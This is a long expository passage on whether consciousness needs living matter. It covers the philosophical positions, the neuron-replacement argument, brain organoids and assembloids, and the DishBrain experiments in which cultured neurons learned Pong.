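The philosopher Ned Block asks whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* classes him among philosophers who have reconsidered the idea that consciousness may depend on "subcomputational" mechanisms, meaning the physical processes that carry out the computations. An electronic calculator and one made of gears can add two numbers by the same computational steps, using different mechanisms. If experience depends on the mechanism, a computer could carry out every computation in a human brain and still feel nothing.

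It is hard to find out whether consciousness needs living matter, because every creature that people are confident is conscious has both brain-like computations and living neurons. Studying these creatures therefore can't easily show which of the two is responsible for consciousness. A computer that did everything a person does would have the computations without the neurons, but nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it was conscious.

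Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru look for a position between functionalism and biological naturalism. They call it biological computationalism, and summarize it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*. They think that brains compute, but in a way that has three unusual properties:

- It is both discrete and continuous. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but this happens among voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly. The firing changes them, and they influence the next firing.
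- It is inseparable across scales. A programmer can ignore the transistors in a computer, but a change in a neuron's ion channels, the tiny pores that let charged particles through, can change the computation itself.
- It is shaped by limits on energy. The brain has little energy to spend, and this affects how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable.

In such a system, they write, "the algorithm is the substrate". They allow that a non-living machine might qualify if its computation had these properties and something other than metabolism limited its energy. In Closer To Truth's more restrictive version of the view, the specific physical properties of biological material are part of the computations that can support consciousness. On the less restrictive version, an engineer may not need cells to build a conscious machine.

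Some silicon already behaves a little like this. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure reconfigurable chips. As Seth recounts, some of the circuits worked only because of where their parts lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to overcome by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. Such a circuit might not have worked on another chip. So a computation can depend heavily on its material even when that material isn't alive.

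The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls a computation "mortal" if it can't be separated from the hardware that carries it out. Ordinary software is "immortal" because another machine can run it, but this requires constant error correction to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. That correction uses a lot of energy, and brains are highly efficient, so they probably don't work that way. If consciousness is a mortal computation, ordinary computers may not be able to produce it. Seth finds this argument provocative because it casts doubt on conscious AI while still treating the mind as computational. But Kleiner notes that Hinton had industrial uses in mind, so mortal machines may not be far off.

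None of this shows that the special properties of brains produce experience. Milinkovic and Aru say only that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, it may require a system organized in this way. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues more generally that a physical difference between a living process and a simulated one doesn't by itself show that biology is necessary for consciousness.

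Part of the dispute is also about what "computation" means. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that consciousness isn't computation, because the physical make-up of a system matters. *Computation & Consciousness* replies that this depends on an ambiguity in the term. If "computation" means what a digital computer does, then Milinkovic and Aru largely agree with Godfrey-Smith. If smooth changes in voltage count as computation too, someone can call consciousness a computation and still think that no digital computer could have it.

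### The functionalist case

Functionalists think that the differences in material matter only if they change how the system is organized. They start from the fact that different things can do the same job. Pain, for example, usually results from injury, draws attention to itself and makes the sufferer want it to stop. Functionalists say that an octopus, whose brain is very different from a human's, could be in pain if something inside it plays the same role. If pain were simply a certain pattern in a human brain, an octopus could never be in pain. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical systems can have the same kind of mental state.

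The octopus example makes it plausible that consciousness doesn't require a human brain, but an octopus is a living animal with neurons, so the example doesn't show that consciousness can exist without life. Even functionalists don't have to think that every material can support consciousness, since a material like soup couldn't keep the necessary parts of a brain in place.

Functionalists don't have to think that running a program is enough for consciousness. Digestion is a function, but it requires real food. A functionalist could hold that consciousness is a function of this kind, or that it depends on electric fields and timing that no program reproduces exactly. Computational functionalism is the further claim that the right computation is enough, and software can be conscious only if that claim is true.

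Functionalism also risks counting too many things as conscious. If any mapping between a system's states and a brain's is enough, a bucket of water could qualify, because the water can be divided into parts whose movements briefly match a brain's organization. Seth cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who avoids this by restricting what can count as a part. For instance, a part must play its role through its own causal powers. Shiller thinks that current neural networks fail such restrictions, and that it may be hard to meet them with non-biological materials. A functionalist can accept these restrictions, but then has less reason to expect conscious computers.

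### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The best-known argument for consciousness in silicon replaces a living brain bit by bit. Others had used the idea before, but Chalmers gave it its most influential form in 1995. It can be worked through with a woman who is looking at a red sunset:

1. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip. The chip receives the same signals as the neuron did and sends the same signals at the same times. The other neurons carry on as before, and she says that the sunset is a vivid red.
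2. The surgeons replace a second neuron, then a third, then a thousandth. The remaining neurons never receive a signal that they wouldn't have received anyway, so she goes on behaving as she would have done.
3. In the end they have replaced all of her roughly 86 billion neurons. She still says that the sunset is a vivid red.
4. Suppose that she is no longer conscious. Her experience must then have vanished either suddenly or gradually.
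5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron in 86 billion turned full consciousness into none, although no other neuron received a different signal.
6. If it vanished gradually, there was a stage at which she experienced only a faint pink. Yet she sincerely called it a vivid red, and nothing was wrong with her reasoning.

Chalmers finds both possibilities very hard to believe and concludes that her experience would stay the same. If so, consciousness requires the way neurons are organized but not living neurons themselves.

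Seth reports Block's objection that the argument assumes what it should prove. If consciousness depends on living matter, her experience would fade as her neurons were replaced. She might not notice, because her experience could change without her experiencing the change. Her reports also can't be evidence that her experience survived, because the set-up guarantees that they would be the same either way.

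Chalmers could reply that it is still implausible for a clear-thinking person to be so wrong about what she sees. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, but their thinking is disturbed and hers isn't. That makes the sixth step uncomfortable for a biological naturalist, though it isn't a contradiction.

The argument also supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. The woman ends up with billions of chips, connected as her neurons were. A program that calculated each neuron's state in turn on a single processor would have a very different physical structure. According to integrated information theory, for instance, consciousness depends on physical cause and effect, so the chips might be conscious while the program wasn't.

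### Whether an exact replacement exists

Biological naturalists can also question the first step. Nobody has a chip that does everything a neuron does, and Seth thinks such a chip may be impossible. He draws on Godfrey-Smith and the philosopher Rosa Cao, who describe how closely a neuron's signals depend on its chemistry.

One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals between neurons. It passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron would have to detect it at an impracticably large number of places, not only at particular contact points. Another example is that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. A chip has no such chemicals, but neighbouring neurons receive the extra signals and may respond to them, so the chip would have to work out when a living cell would have needed to fire.

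A functionalist can accept this and propose a more complicated chip that simulates the missing chemistry and fires at the right times. Once chips have replaced every neuron, they don't need real nitric oxide, because they can exchange messages about simulated gas. The biological naturalist will reply that the simulation can only be approximate. Small errors would make the woman behave differently, and then we would have no reason to assume her experience stayed the same.

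But people stay conscious as their brains change. Coffee changes the timing of signals in the brain, and neurons die as people grow older. So a chip may only have to match the neurons it replaces to within the brain's ordinary variation. It isn't known whether a chip could match them that closely, or which changes a person can undergo and stay conscious. The biological naturalist's reply therefore shows only that the replacement might fail.

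Both sides could accept the first step more easily if the replacement were a living neuron grown from stem cells. A brain rebuilt entirely from such neurons would presumably be conscious if the neurons connected and worked like the originals. Kak could take some encouragement from this. But the woman's consciousness would depend partly on how the surgeons connected the neurons, and the same number of neurons in a dish wouldn't have those connections.

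### How far the experts disagree

Experts give such different answers partly because they disagree about what to look at. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish five levels for describing a system. The first three are its behaviour, its computations, and its physical pattern of cause and effect. The last two add how an organism regulates itself and how it interacts with its environment. In this scheme, theories in which the material matters restrict what can realize the organization at these levels.

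Their mathematical model asks how likely each level is to be the decisive one (*w*) and how likely the system is to be conscious if that level is decisive (*p*). The overall probability is a weighted average:

probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₅*p*₅

Suppose, for illustration, that a language model has a 50% chance of being conscious if computations are decisive and a 2% chance if self-regulation is. Someone who gives 60% weight to computations, 40% to self-regulation and none to the other levels gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.308, or about 31%. Someone who gives 10% to computations and 90% to self-regulation gets about 7%. These two people reach very different results even though they agree on everything about the language model.

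Chandaria and colleagues worked out examples for current language models in which the probability ranged from below 1% to roughly 80%. They chose the inputs to show how much the assumptions matter, and warn against reading the range as an empirical estimate. Still, such a wide range is a good reason not to rely on any single expert's figure. The co-authors include Seth and several Google DeepMind researchers, and they may not all share every view in the report.

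### Why living tissue isn't enough

Even if biological naturalists are right that consciousness requires life, living tissue isn't necessarily conscious. A patient under deep general anaesthesia has a complete living brain but, as far as anyone can tell, experiences nothing, so the brain must also be working in the right way.

An engineered tissue usually has much less than that patient. Seth calls neural organoids an interesting test case because they typically have no body and no environment to deal with. If consciousness depends on regulating a body, they may be less likely to be conscious. If it depends only on living neural tissue with the right activity, they could be conscious without a body. He also discusses biobots made of frog cells or human windpipe cells. They show that cells can do surprising things outside their usual place, but he sees no direct connection to consciousness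 yet.

Biological naturalism can therefore rule out some alternatives to the tissue in Kak's proposal without showing that the tissue would be conscious. Functionalism doesn't require cells but allows them, since they could also have the right organization. On either view, anyone who wanted to make conscious tissue would have to find out what it needs besides living cells.

The table applies each position to four things an engineer might build. "Brain-like hardware" means chips that imitate the physical workings of neurons instead of just simulating them in software. Most entries for organoids and biobots are inferences from each position, not statements by its defenders.

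| Position | Digital computer | Brain-like hardware | Neural organoid | Biobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Yes, with the right program | Yes, with the right computations | Only if its cells carry out the right computations | Only if its cells carry out the right computations |
| Searle's causal powers | Not just by running a program | Yes, if it has the same powers as a brain | Possibly, if its neurons work together as a brain's do | Only if its cells have those powers |
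| Seth's biological naturalism | Very unlikely | Only if it is in some sense alive | Possibly, but the lack of a body may rule it out | Possibly, but being alive is not enough |
| The "meat machine" view that Block considers | Perhaps not, even with the right computations | Depends on whether it copies the necessary mechanisms | Possibly, if those mechanisms are present and active | Doubtful if it has no neurons |
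| Biological computationalism | Probably not in its present form | Possibly, if it computes as brains do | Possibly, if it is organized in the right way | Possibly, if it is organized in the right way |

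## Choosing what to build, and why

Kak wants people to engineer structures that are or could become conscious. Most researchers who grow neural tissue have other aims, such as understanding a disease or building a better computer, and any consciousness in their tissue would be a by-product.

### Who wants conscious tissue

Kak described his living machines as "variations on life forms as we know them", which leaves open what cells an engineer should use and how to arrange them. In *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues (2017) try to find more specific principles that engineers would need to build conscious machines. They start with how doctors assess patients with brain injuries. Doctors rate wakefulness and awareness separately, because a patient in a vegetative state can be awake without being aware of anything.

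To apply these ratings to machines, Arsiwalla and colleagues generalize wakefulness to autonomy, meaning how well a system regulates and preserves itself, and awareness to the ability to process information. They add a third scale for social life, because they think consciousness may have evolved to help animals deal with others whose intentions they can't see. On each scale, a system's complexity *C* is the information that the whole generates minus the information that its parts generate separately:

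*C* = *I*(whole) − [*I*(part 1) + *I*(part 2) + …]

In a simple example, two switches start on or off at random, and *I* is the number of bits that their present state reveals about their state a moment earlier. If each switch copies the other, the pair reveals 2 bits, but neither switch reveals anything about its own past, so *C* is 2. If each switch keeps its own setting, the pair still reveals 2 bits, but each switch reveals 1 bit about its own past, so *C* is 0. So the formula measures how much the parts interact. Two switches presumably feel nothing, so a positive score isn't enough for consciousness. Arsiwalla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether there is a minimum score for it.

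The three scales form a map with human beings in the top corner. AI systems of the time, such as the Go program AlphaGo, score high on computation but low on autonomy and social life. Artificial cells have some autonomy but can hardly compute. A large region in the middle is empty, which Arsiwalla and colleagues take as a hint that new kinds of machine are possible. However, they placed the systems by rough comparison, without calculating *C* for each, and the region may be empty because nothing could exist there. They also concluded that no synthetic system came anywhere near meeting their criteria. Language models would now score higher on computation, but they still don't have to keep themselves alive.

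A system doesn't need to be made of cells to have a place on the map. Arsiwalla and colleagues allow for consciousness in organisms, synthetic systems, groups, and virtual agents that exist entirely inside a simulation. They consider only the aspects of consciousness that an outsider can describe objectively, so a machine could reach the top corner of the map and still leave people wondering whether it felt anything.

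In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, Levin (2022) aims instead to recognize and compare minds of every kind, including ones engineers have yet to build. He uses "cognition" broadly enough to include the simple ways a cell adapts to its surroundings. In his framework, every system has a place on a continuous scale of "persuadability", which depends on what kind of intervention works best to change its behaviour. For instance, a clock needs a screwdriver, but a dog can learn from rewards. Researchers have to find a system's place by experiment because they can't infer it from the system's material or origin.

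Levin expects engineers to combine living tissue with robotics in any proportion, and asks how many living cells a robot would need before it had "true" cognition. He thinks there is no sharp line. If he is right, Kak's word "only" is hard to defend, because it requires a line between biological machines and the rest. But the two ends of a continuum can still differ, as day and night do. Most of Levin's article is about cognitive function, so placing an organoid on his scale might not show whether it has experiences.

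The organoid intelligence programme is the clearest case of people wanting neural tissue because it is useful. Smirnova and colleagues (2023), in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, propose to turn neural organoids into computers by enlarging them, surrounding them with electrodes, connecting them to sensors and machines, and training them with feedback. They state that the programme "does not aim to recreate human consciousness" and seeks only functions related to learning, cognition and computing. That aim does not rule out a simpler kind of consciousness, which might come with those functions whether or not anyone wanted it.

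### What the tissue would be for

One reason to build a conscious structure is to test theories of consciousness. If a theory implies that a certain organization is enough for experience, someone could build a system with that organization and check whether it is conscious. The obstacle is that there is no agreed test for consciousness. Arsiwalla and colleagues argue more generally that artificial systems allow research that natural ones don't. Testing a theory this way does require a structure that might be conscious, though one that turned out not to be could also be informative.

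Theories of learning are easier to test, because researchers can observe learning in what the tissue does. Smirnova and colleagues point out that in a whole animal, other processes compensate for whatever the experimenter changes, which makes the results hard to interpret. An organoid would give researchers more control, and it wouldn't have to be conscious.

Another reason is to get more adaptable machines. Smirnova and colleagues note that people learn to tell "same" from "different" from about ten examples and honeybees from about a hundred, while a machine in 2018 failed to learn it from ten million. AlphaGo trained on 160,000 games, which a person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to complete. These figures compare machines with whole brains that evolved for the job, not with organoids. Astra's results in unfamiliar games suggest that the figures are also becoming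 outdated.

An adaptable machine would have to be conscious only if consciousness contributed to its adaptability. Arsiwalla and colleagues offer an argument that it does:

1. An agent has to work out how to act, why, on what, where and when. If there are other agents around, it also has to work out who they are and what they intend.
2. With only a few others, it can learn their habits from experience. With a great many, this may take more computing power and memory than it has.
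3. It therefore needs a way to infer hidden intentions, including its own.
4. Consciousness provides this, by keeping a temporary internal model of the situation and the agents in it.

This is a plausible account of what consciousness is good for. But a program can also keep a model of other agents' intentions, and the argument contains no reason why that model would have to come with conscious experience.

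A computer doesn't have to be conscious to be energy-efficient. Smirnova and colleagues point out that the brain uses much less power than a supercomputer, but they warn that an organoid computer's energy needs would be very different from a body's, partly because running a cell culture takes energy.

The best practical reason is medical. Trials of Alzheimer's drugs have mostly failed, partly because animals reproduce only some aspects of the disease. An organoid grown from a patient's cells has that patient's genes, so researchers can compare it with one from a healthy donor and try drugs on both. Usually this doesn't require consciousness either. If a gene makes young neurons migrate too slowly, they will migrate slowly whether or not the tissue feels anything. The exceptions are disorders of experience, such as chronic pain, because a model that can't suffer leaves out the symptom patients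 want relieved. Even then, a drug that calms the relevant neurons in a dish might be worth trying in people.

### Growing a neural organoid

According to *In vitro human cell culture models in a bench‐to‐bedside approach to epilepsy*, Lancaster and colleagues grew the first brain organoid in 2013, using cells from healthy donors and from patients with microcephaly, a condition in which the brain is unusually small. Recipes differ, but a typical one looks like this:

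1. Take a sample of skin or blood from a donor.
2. Reprogram the cells into induced pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into almost any type of cell in the body.
3. Let the stem cells gather into a small ball, called an embryoid body.
4. Add molecules that steer the cells towards becoming brain tissue. In one recipe in *The Application and Challenges of Brain Organoids*, the molecules added in the first week block two of the signals that cells use to guide their development, BMP and TGF-β. In the second week, another molecule activates a third signal, Wnt.
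5. Put the ball into a droplet of gel, which stands in for the material that surrounds cells in the body. Some recipes skip this step.
6. Keep the ball moving in a spinning tank or on a shaker, so that it gets enough oxygen and nutrients.

The researcher sets the conditions, but the cells divide, specialize and connect by themselves, so an organoid is a good example of the self-organization that Kak found missing in computers. An organoid also takes time to develop. *The Application of Brain Organoids* reports that calcium signals, a sign of active cells, appear after about 50 days, and that researchers have detected spontaneous currents at the connections between neurons after four months.

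A young organoid mainly contains neurons, the precursor cells that produce them, and star-shaped support cells called astrocytes. It usually lacks mature oligodendrocytes, the cells that wrap nerve fibres in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. However, Smirnova and colleagues describe organoids in which about 40% of the fibres had myelin, compared with about 50% in the human brain, though nobody had yet shown that the myelin made those organoids work better.

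The lack of blood vessels limits an organoid's size. Oxygen and nutrients have to soak in from outside, and Smirnova and colleagues put their average reach at about 0.3 mm. Organoids can grow to 3 or 4 mm across, but then the cells in the middle die. If everything deeper than 0.3 mm died, a round organoid 4 mm across would have a living shell that made up only about 39% of its volume:

1 − (1.7 / 2)³ ≈ 0.39

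Organoids grown at Johns Hopkins University avoid this by staying below 0.5 mm, but they contain fewer than 100,000 cells. The programme aims for about 10 million. At the same density, an organoid with that many cells would be roughly 2.3 mm across, and its centre would be more than 1 mm from the nearest nutrients. Researchers are therefore working on tiny channels that pump fluid through the tissue, and on organoids that grow their own blood vessels.

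An organoid also has no senses or muscles, so engineers have to supply its input and output. Smirnova and colleagues grow organoids inside soft shells covered with electrodes, modelled on the caps that record brain waves from the scalp. They also consider inserting a thin silicon probe. It would be within range of about 14% of the cells in an organoid 1 mm across, but even the best probes detect fewer than 1% of the neurons within range, because most neurons are silent most of the time. Attaching a retinal organoid, which contains the eye's light-sensitive tissue, might provide simple vision, but Smirnova and colleagues say they are still far from controlling how neurons connect.

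### Five years in a dish

Human brains take about two decades to mature, while most organoids resemble only a fetal brain. In August 2026, Faravelli, Antón-Bolaños and colleagues reported keeping organoids alive for more than five years (*Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years*). The previous record was 694 days, according to Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record*. Each organoid was about the size of a peppercorn and contained more than a million cells.

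The cells aged on a human schedule. The chemical marks on a developing brain's DNA change in a predictable order, and the marks in the organoids changed in the same order, reaching stages that a brain goes through after birth. The researchers also mixed precursor cells from nine-month-old organoids with precursors from 15-day-old ones. According to The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule*, the older cells skipped the early steps and within two weeks produced types of cell that normally appear after about two months. The researchers call this a memory of development, though it reflects only the cells' own age, not anything that had happened around them.

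The neurons did less well than the headline suggests, as the organoids increasingly lost neuronal signals from about one year onwards. In a separate experiment, the team moved young organoids to a different growth fluid that encourages electrical activity. After a year, all of them fired in strong bursts, while none of those in the ordinary fluid did. The team followed this activity for two years, a shorter time than organoids have been shown to survive.

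The study provides good evidence that brain cells can mature without a body, but weaker evidence about working circuits. Alysson Muotri, an organoid researcher who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that gene activity doesn't always show which proteins a cell makes. Even a five-year-old organoid with healthy neurons, unlike a five-year-old child, would never have seen, touched or done anything. Scientific American compares organoids to navy beans and says they have very little in common with a functional human brain.

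Keeping organoids in culture for a long time is also expensive. Some of the laboratory's organoids are now seven years old, but Paola Arlotta, who led the work, wants to make organoids mature faster rather than keep them longer. She doesn't know whether speeding up their development would produce the same tissue.

### Joining brain regions together

A brain depends on connections between regions that do different jobs. An ordinary organoid can contain several regions, but they form partly at random. *Brain organoids as models of extracellular vesicle–mediated human neural communication* therefore describes ordinary organoids as poorly suited to studying how one region affects another. Researchers can make the arrangement more orderly by attaching a cluster of cells that releases a signalling protein called sonic hedgehog. Smirnova and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a cluster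 gave an organoid a front, back, top and bottom.

The other approach is to grow each region separately and let the organoids fuse into an assembloid. This lets researchers choose the regions, but it loses some of the gradual transitions and natural boundaries of a developing brain, as *Organizers in a dish* points out. Assembloids can also include tissue from outside the brain. In one kind, cortical neurons connect to spinal cord neurons, which connect to muscle fibres, giving the tissue an output of its own.

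The most impressive assembloid so far has an input instead. Goldman (2025), in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish*, describes how Sergiu Pasca's team at Stanford rebuilt the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain:

1. The team grew four kinds of organoid. They represented the sensory neurons just outside the spinal cord, the spinal cord itself, the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and the part of the cortex that processes touch and pain. Each was about 2.5 mm across and contained nearly a million cells.
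2. They lined up the four organoids in this order and waited. After about 100 days, the organoids had fused into a chain about 1 cm long.
3. Waves of activity began to travel along the chain without any stimulation, from the sensory end to the cortex.
4. When the team added capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers burn, to the sensory organoid, it set off waves immediately.

To check the connections, the team used a rabies virus, which passes between connected neurons. *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* reports that the virus and calcium imaging together showed that the sensory neurons were connected to the spinal neurons, and the spinal neurons to the thalamus.

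The team also altered NaV1.7, a sodium channel in sensory neurons. People with one rare mutation in it suffer extreme pain, and people whose channel doesn't work feel none. The mutation for extreme pain produced more frequent waves in the assembloid. When the team disabled the channel, the sensory neurons still fired in response to a painful chemical, but the rest of the chain no longer fired in step with them. This surprised the team, who could see it only because they had the whole pathway in one dish. The result suggests that a drug might relieve pain by disrupting coordination without silencing the neurons.

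Pasca says the assembloid feels no pain, because it lacks the brain regions that make pain unpleasant. He infers this from what those regions do in people; the team did not measure it. Bannister, an outside expert quoted in The Scientist's *Neural assembloids recreate a key pain sensing circuit in a dish*, agrees that the assembloid can't model the experience of pain, and adds that it lacks the pathway from the brain back down to the spinal cord. For medical research, she would like a model with pathways in both directions. Such an assembloid would be more useful, but Pasca's reassurance would become less convincing as researchers added the missing parts.

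### Giving the tissue a body

Researchers have implanted human organoids in the brains of rats, where the organoids take on functions specific to the region around them, according to the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Insights Into Sensory Symptoms in Autism and Other Disorders*. Unlike an organoid in a dish, a graft that connects to the rat's brain can receive signals from real senses and help control a real body.

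This is useful for studying how human neurons work in a living brain, but it does little to advance Kak's proposal. A rat is presumably conscious already, so if it remained conscious with a human graft, that wouldn't show that the graft had experiences of its own, or that the same tissue would have them outside the rat.

Biobots, which include xenobots made from frog cells and anthrobots made from human windpipe cells, have simple bodies of their own. Levin finds them interesting because cells with ordinary genes can form a body unlike any that evolution produced, so you can't predict the result from the genes. He also describes tadpoles with eyes on their tails instead of their heads, which can still learn visual tasks. Living tissue can evidently cope with unfamiliar bodies, which supports Kak's claim that it is flexible.

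However, the tadpole has a brain, and most biobots have no neurons. Versions with neurons come closer to what Kak has in mind, but to work as a brain, the neurons would also need connections that turn what the biobot senses into suitable action. Evolution has shaped how those connections form in a tadpole. A biobot has no such history, so its makers would have to rely on self-organization or training.

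The table compares the routes. Several entries, especially those on reproducibility, are rough judgments because nobody has tested all the routes side by side.

| Route | Complexity | Input and output | Reproducibility | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-region organoid | From under 100,000 to over a million cells, mostly from one region | Chemicals, electrodes or light | Fairly good with standard recipes, but organoids still vary | No blood supply |
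| Multi-region organoid | Several regions in one tissue | Same as for a single region | Poor if the regions form at random, better with a signalling source | Controlling where each region forms |
| Assembloid | Several chosen regions, with about 4 million cells in the pain pathway | Can include sensory neurons or muscle | Better control over the parts than over their connections | No blood supply, and unnatural boundaries between regions |
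| Organoid in a rat | Human tissue connected to a whole brain | The rat's senses and body | Probably varies with the position and growth of the graft | Telling the graft's contribution from the rat's |
| Biobot | A small cluster of cells, usually without neurons | Movement and simple responses to its surroundings | Uncertain, since the cells partly shape themselves | No brain-like circuits |

Anyone who wanted to make conscious tissue outside an animal would probably start with assembloids, because they can combine several brain regions with an input and an output. But the pain-pathway assembloid has less than 1/42,000 as many cells as an adult human brain, and nobody knows which regions a conscious assembloid would need.

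### Whether it has to be alive

Arsiwalla and colleagues compare the search for conscious machines with the history of flight. Early designers studied birds and insects, but the aeroplane came from understanding the laws of aerodynamics and applying them in a new form. Likewise, engineers might study brains, find out which processes matter for consciousness, and reproduce them in hardware without cells. On this view, Kak's argument supports using any material with the right dynamics, not only tissue.

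The analogy depends on people discovering the equivalent of aerodynamics for consciousness. Designers of conscious machines also have no test like seeing whether an aeroplane gets off the ground. Biological naturalists would add that aeroplanes fly without being birds, and that consciousness may be more like being a bird than like flying.

Tissue has one advantage over hardware. Pasca says of his assembloids that "we don't need to know the details of assembly", as long as his team makes the parts and puts them together correctly. The cells then find one another and connect. An engineer copying the tissue's dynamics in a chip would first have to know which ones matter.

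The same advantage makes tissue less useful for testing theories. A conscious assembloid, like a conscious animal, wouldn't show whether its wiring or its living matter was responsible. Someone who wants to test whether Kak is right about biology would therefore have a reason to also build a non-living system with the same dynamics and compare it with the tissue, provided that somebody had found a way to detect consciousness in both.

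Hardware could also compete on energy and adaptability. Smirnova and colleagues themselves hope that organoids will lead to new algorithms for AI, and ordinary computers would then use some of what people learned from the tissue. Drug researchers, however, need living cells, preferably human ones, because a chip has no sodium channels for a drug to block. But they don't need the cells to be conscious, and for most purposes would presumably prefer that they weren't.

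Kak's proposal needs a purpose that only a living, conscious structure could serve. Adaptability would qualify if consciousness made machines more adaptable and only living things could be conscious, but there is little evidence for either premise. An engineer who just wants an adaptable machine can leave both questions open and compare how well living neurons and a computer learn the same task.

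## Training living neurons to do tasks

Neurons in a dish can't see a game or hold a joystick, so anyone who wants to compare them with a computer first has to connect them to the task. Researchers do this with a multielectrode array, a chip covered in tiny electrodes that can both record from the cells growing on it and stimulate them. The array and a computer form a closed loop:

1. The computer simulates the task and encodes its current state as electrical pulses. For example, it might stimulate one electrode when a ball is high and another when the ball is low.
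2. The neurons respond with spikes, the brief electrical signals by which they also affect one another.
3. The computer counts the spikes at certain electrodes and decodes them as an action, such as moving a paddle up.
4. The action changes the simulated situation, which changes the next pulses.
5. In most experiments the computer also delivers feedback, an extra signal that depends on how well the action worked.

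Play may improve because the cells changed, because the experimenters adjusted the codes, or because an algorithm learned which feedback to give, so it matters where in the loop the learning happened.

The engineer Steve Potter and his colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulated animal, which they called an animat, and later to robots. Thomas DeMarse had a culture control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft, and the culture got better at keeping the flight stable, according to *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*. Some early systems did not learn. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, a 2008 paper from Potter's group, describes some that had no set goal and others that avoided obstacles or followed objects using fixed responses.

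### Pong in a dish

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, the best-known of these systems. The team grew a flat layer of cells on an array and connected it to a simplified version of Pong, an arcade game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Each culture contained about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or up to about a million grown from human stem cells.

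Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the neurons. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which electrode delivered the pulses, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. The computer compared the activity in two "motor regions" elsewhere on the chip and moved the paddle up if the first was more active or down if the second was.

After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of pulses at random places and times. Then, after a four-second pause, the ball started again in a random direction.

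This feedback contains no obvious reward. Kagan and colleagues, who include Karl Friston, derived it from Friston's free energy principle. If a self-organizing system acts to keep its signals predictable, the neurons should come to avoid missing the ball, because a miss leads to random pulses. If a random pulse is equally likely to come from any of the eight electrodes, its surprisal is −ln(1/8), or about 2.1. A pulse that the neurons' model predicts with certainty has a surprisal of 0, so hitting the ball would lower the average surprisal.

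Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the team compared the first five minutes with the rest. It also ran several controls:

- arrays that held nutrient fluid but no cells
- living cultures whose activity moved the paddle although they received no information about the ball
- a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle
- kidney cells, which are alive but electrically inactive

Only the neurons that received information about the ball improved significantly. In the last 15 minutes, both the mouse and the human cultures had longer rallies on average than the empty arrays, the resting cultures and the noise simulation, and they missed fewer serves than at the start. The paddle moved most in the noise simulation, which played no better than the other controls, so more movement doesn't explain the result.

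In an early pilot study, the software sometimes recorded its own stimulation as cell activity, which could have moved the paddle even when the cells had not fired. To rule this out, the team had the later version discard signals from the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse.

### How much the neurons learned

The improvement was modest in practical terms. The cultures played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, or about one every 17 seconds. The random pulses and the pause took up eight of those seconds, so the ball stayed in play for about nine seconds at a time. Kagan and colleagues counted a rally as "long" if it had more than three hits. In the last 15 minutes, the human cultures had significantly more long rallies than the noise simulation, but not significantly more than the empty arrays or the resting cultures.

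The human cultures also started out worse than the empty arrays and the noise, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a bad start. A test of their improvement gave *p* = 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, but this value seems to have been calculated as if all 138 sessions were independent. The sessions came from only 11 cultures, and those with the same culture presumably resemble one another. The learning may well be real, but the *p*-value probably overstates the evidence for it.

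In a second experiment, the team varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual signals. A second received no signals for a few seconds after a miss, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. For a third, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Only the first group improved significantly over time, but the second still did better than the third in the last 15 minutes. The neurons therefore needed some consequence of missing the ball as well as information about it.

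This fits the free energy principle, but it doesn't show that unpredictability caused the learning. The random pulses also had twice the voltage of the regular ones and lasted 40 times as long. Perhaps strong, prolonged stimulation disrupts whatever connections led to a miss, while a short, regular burst strengthens those that led to a hit. Kagan and colleagues mention such a mechanism and see it as compatible with their theory. They also found that silence disordered the neurons' activity even more than the random pulses did, yet led to less learning. They call their findings on the theory "not conclusive". A cleaner test would compare random and regular pulses of the same strength and duration.

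Learning in this sense may not require life. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues mention an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled material without cells, also improved at a version of Pong. They conclude that researchers need appropriate controls and should interpret apparent learning carefully. Improving at Pong therefore can't by itself show that living matter has a special ability, though the hydrogel result doesn't show that DishBrain's neurons changed in the same way.

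### The word "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues call the neurons sentient in their title and refer to "sentient behavior" in their conclusion. By sentient they mean "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition that DishBrain arguably meets.

None of the DishBrain experiments measured whether the neurons felt anything when they missed the ball, so the experiments provide no evidence of sentience in the stronger sense. The weaker definition would also cover a simple program that gradually improves at Pong, and *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* mentions people who call even plants sentient.

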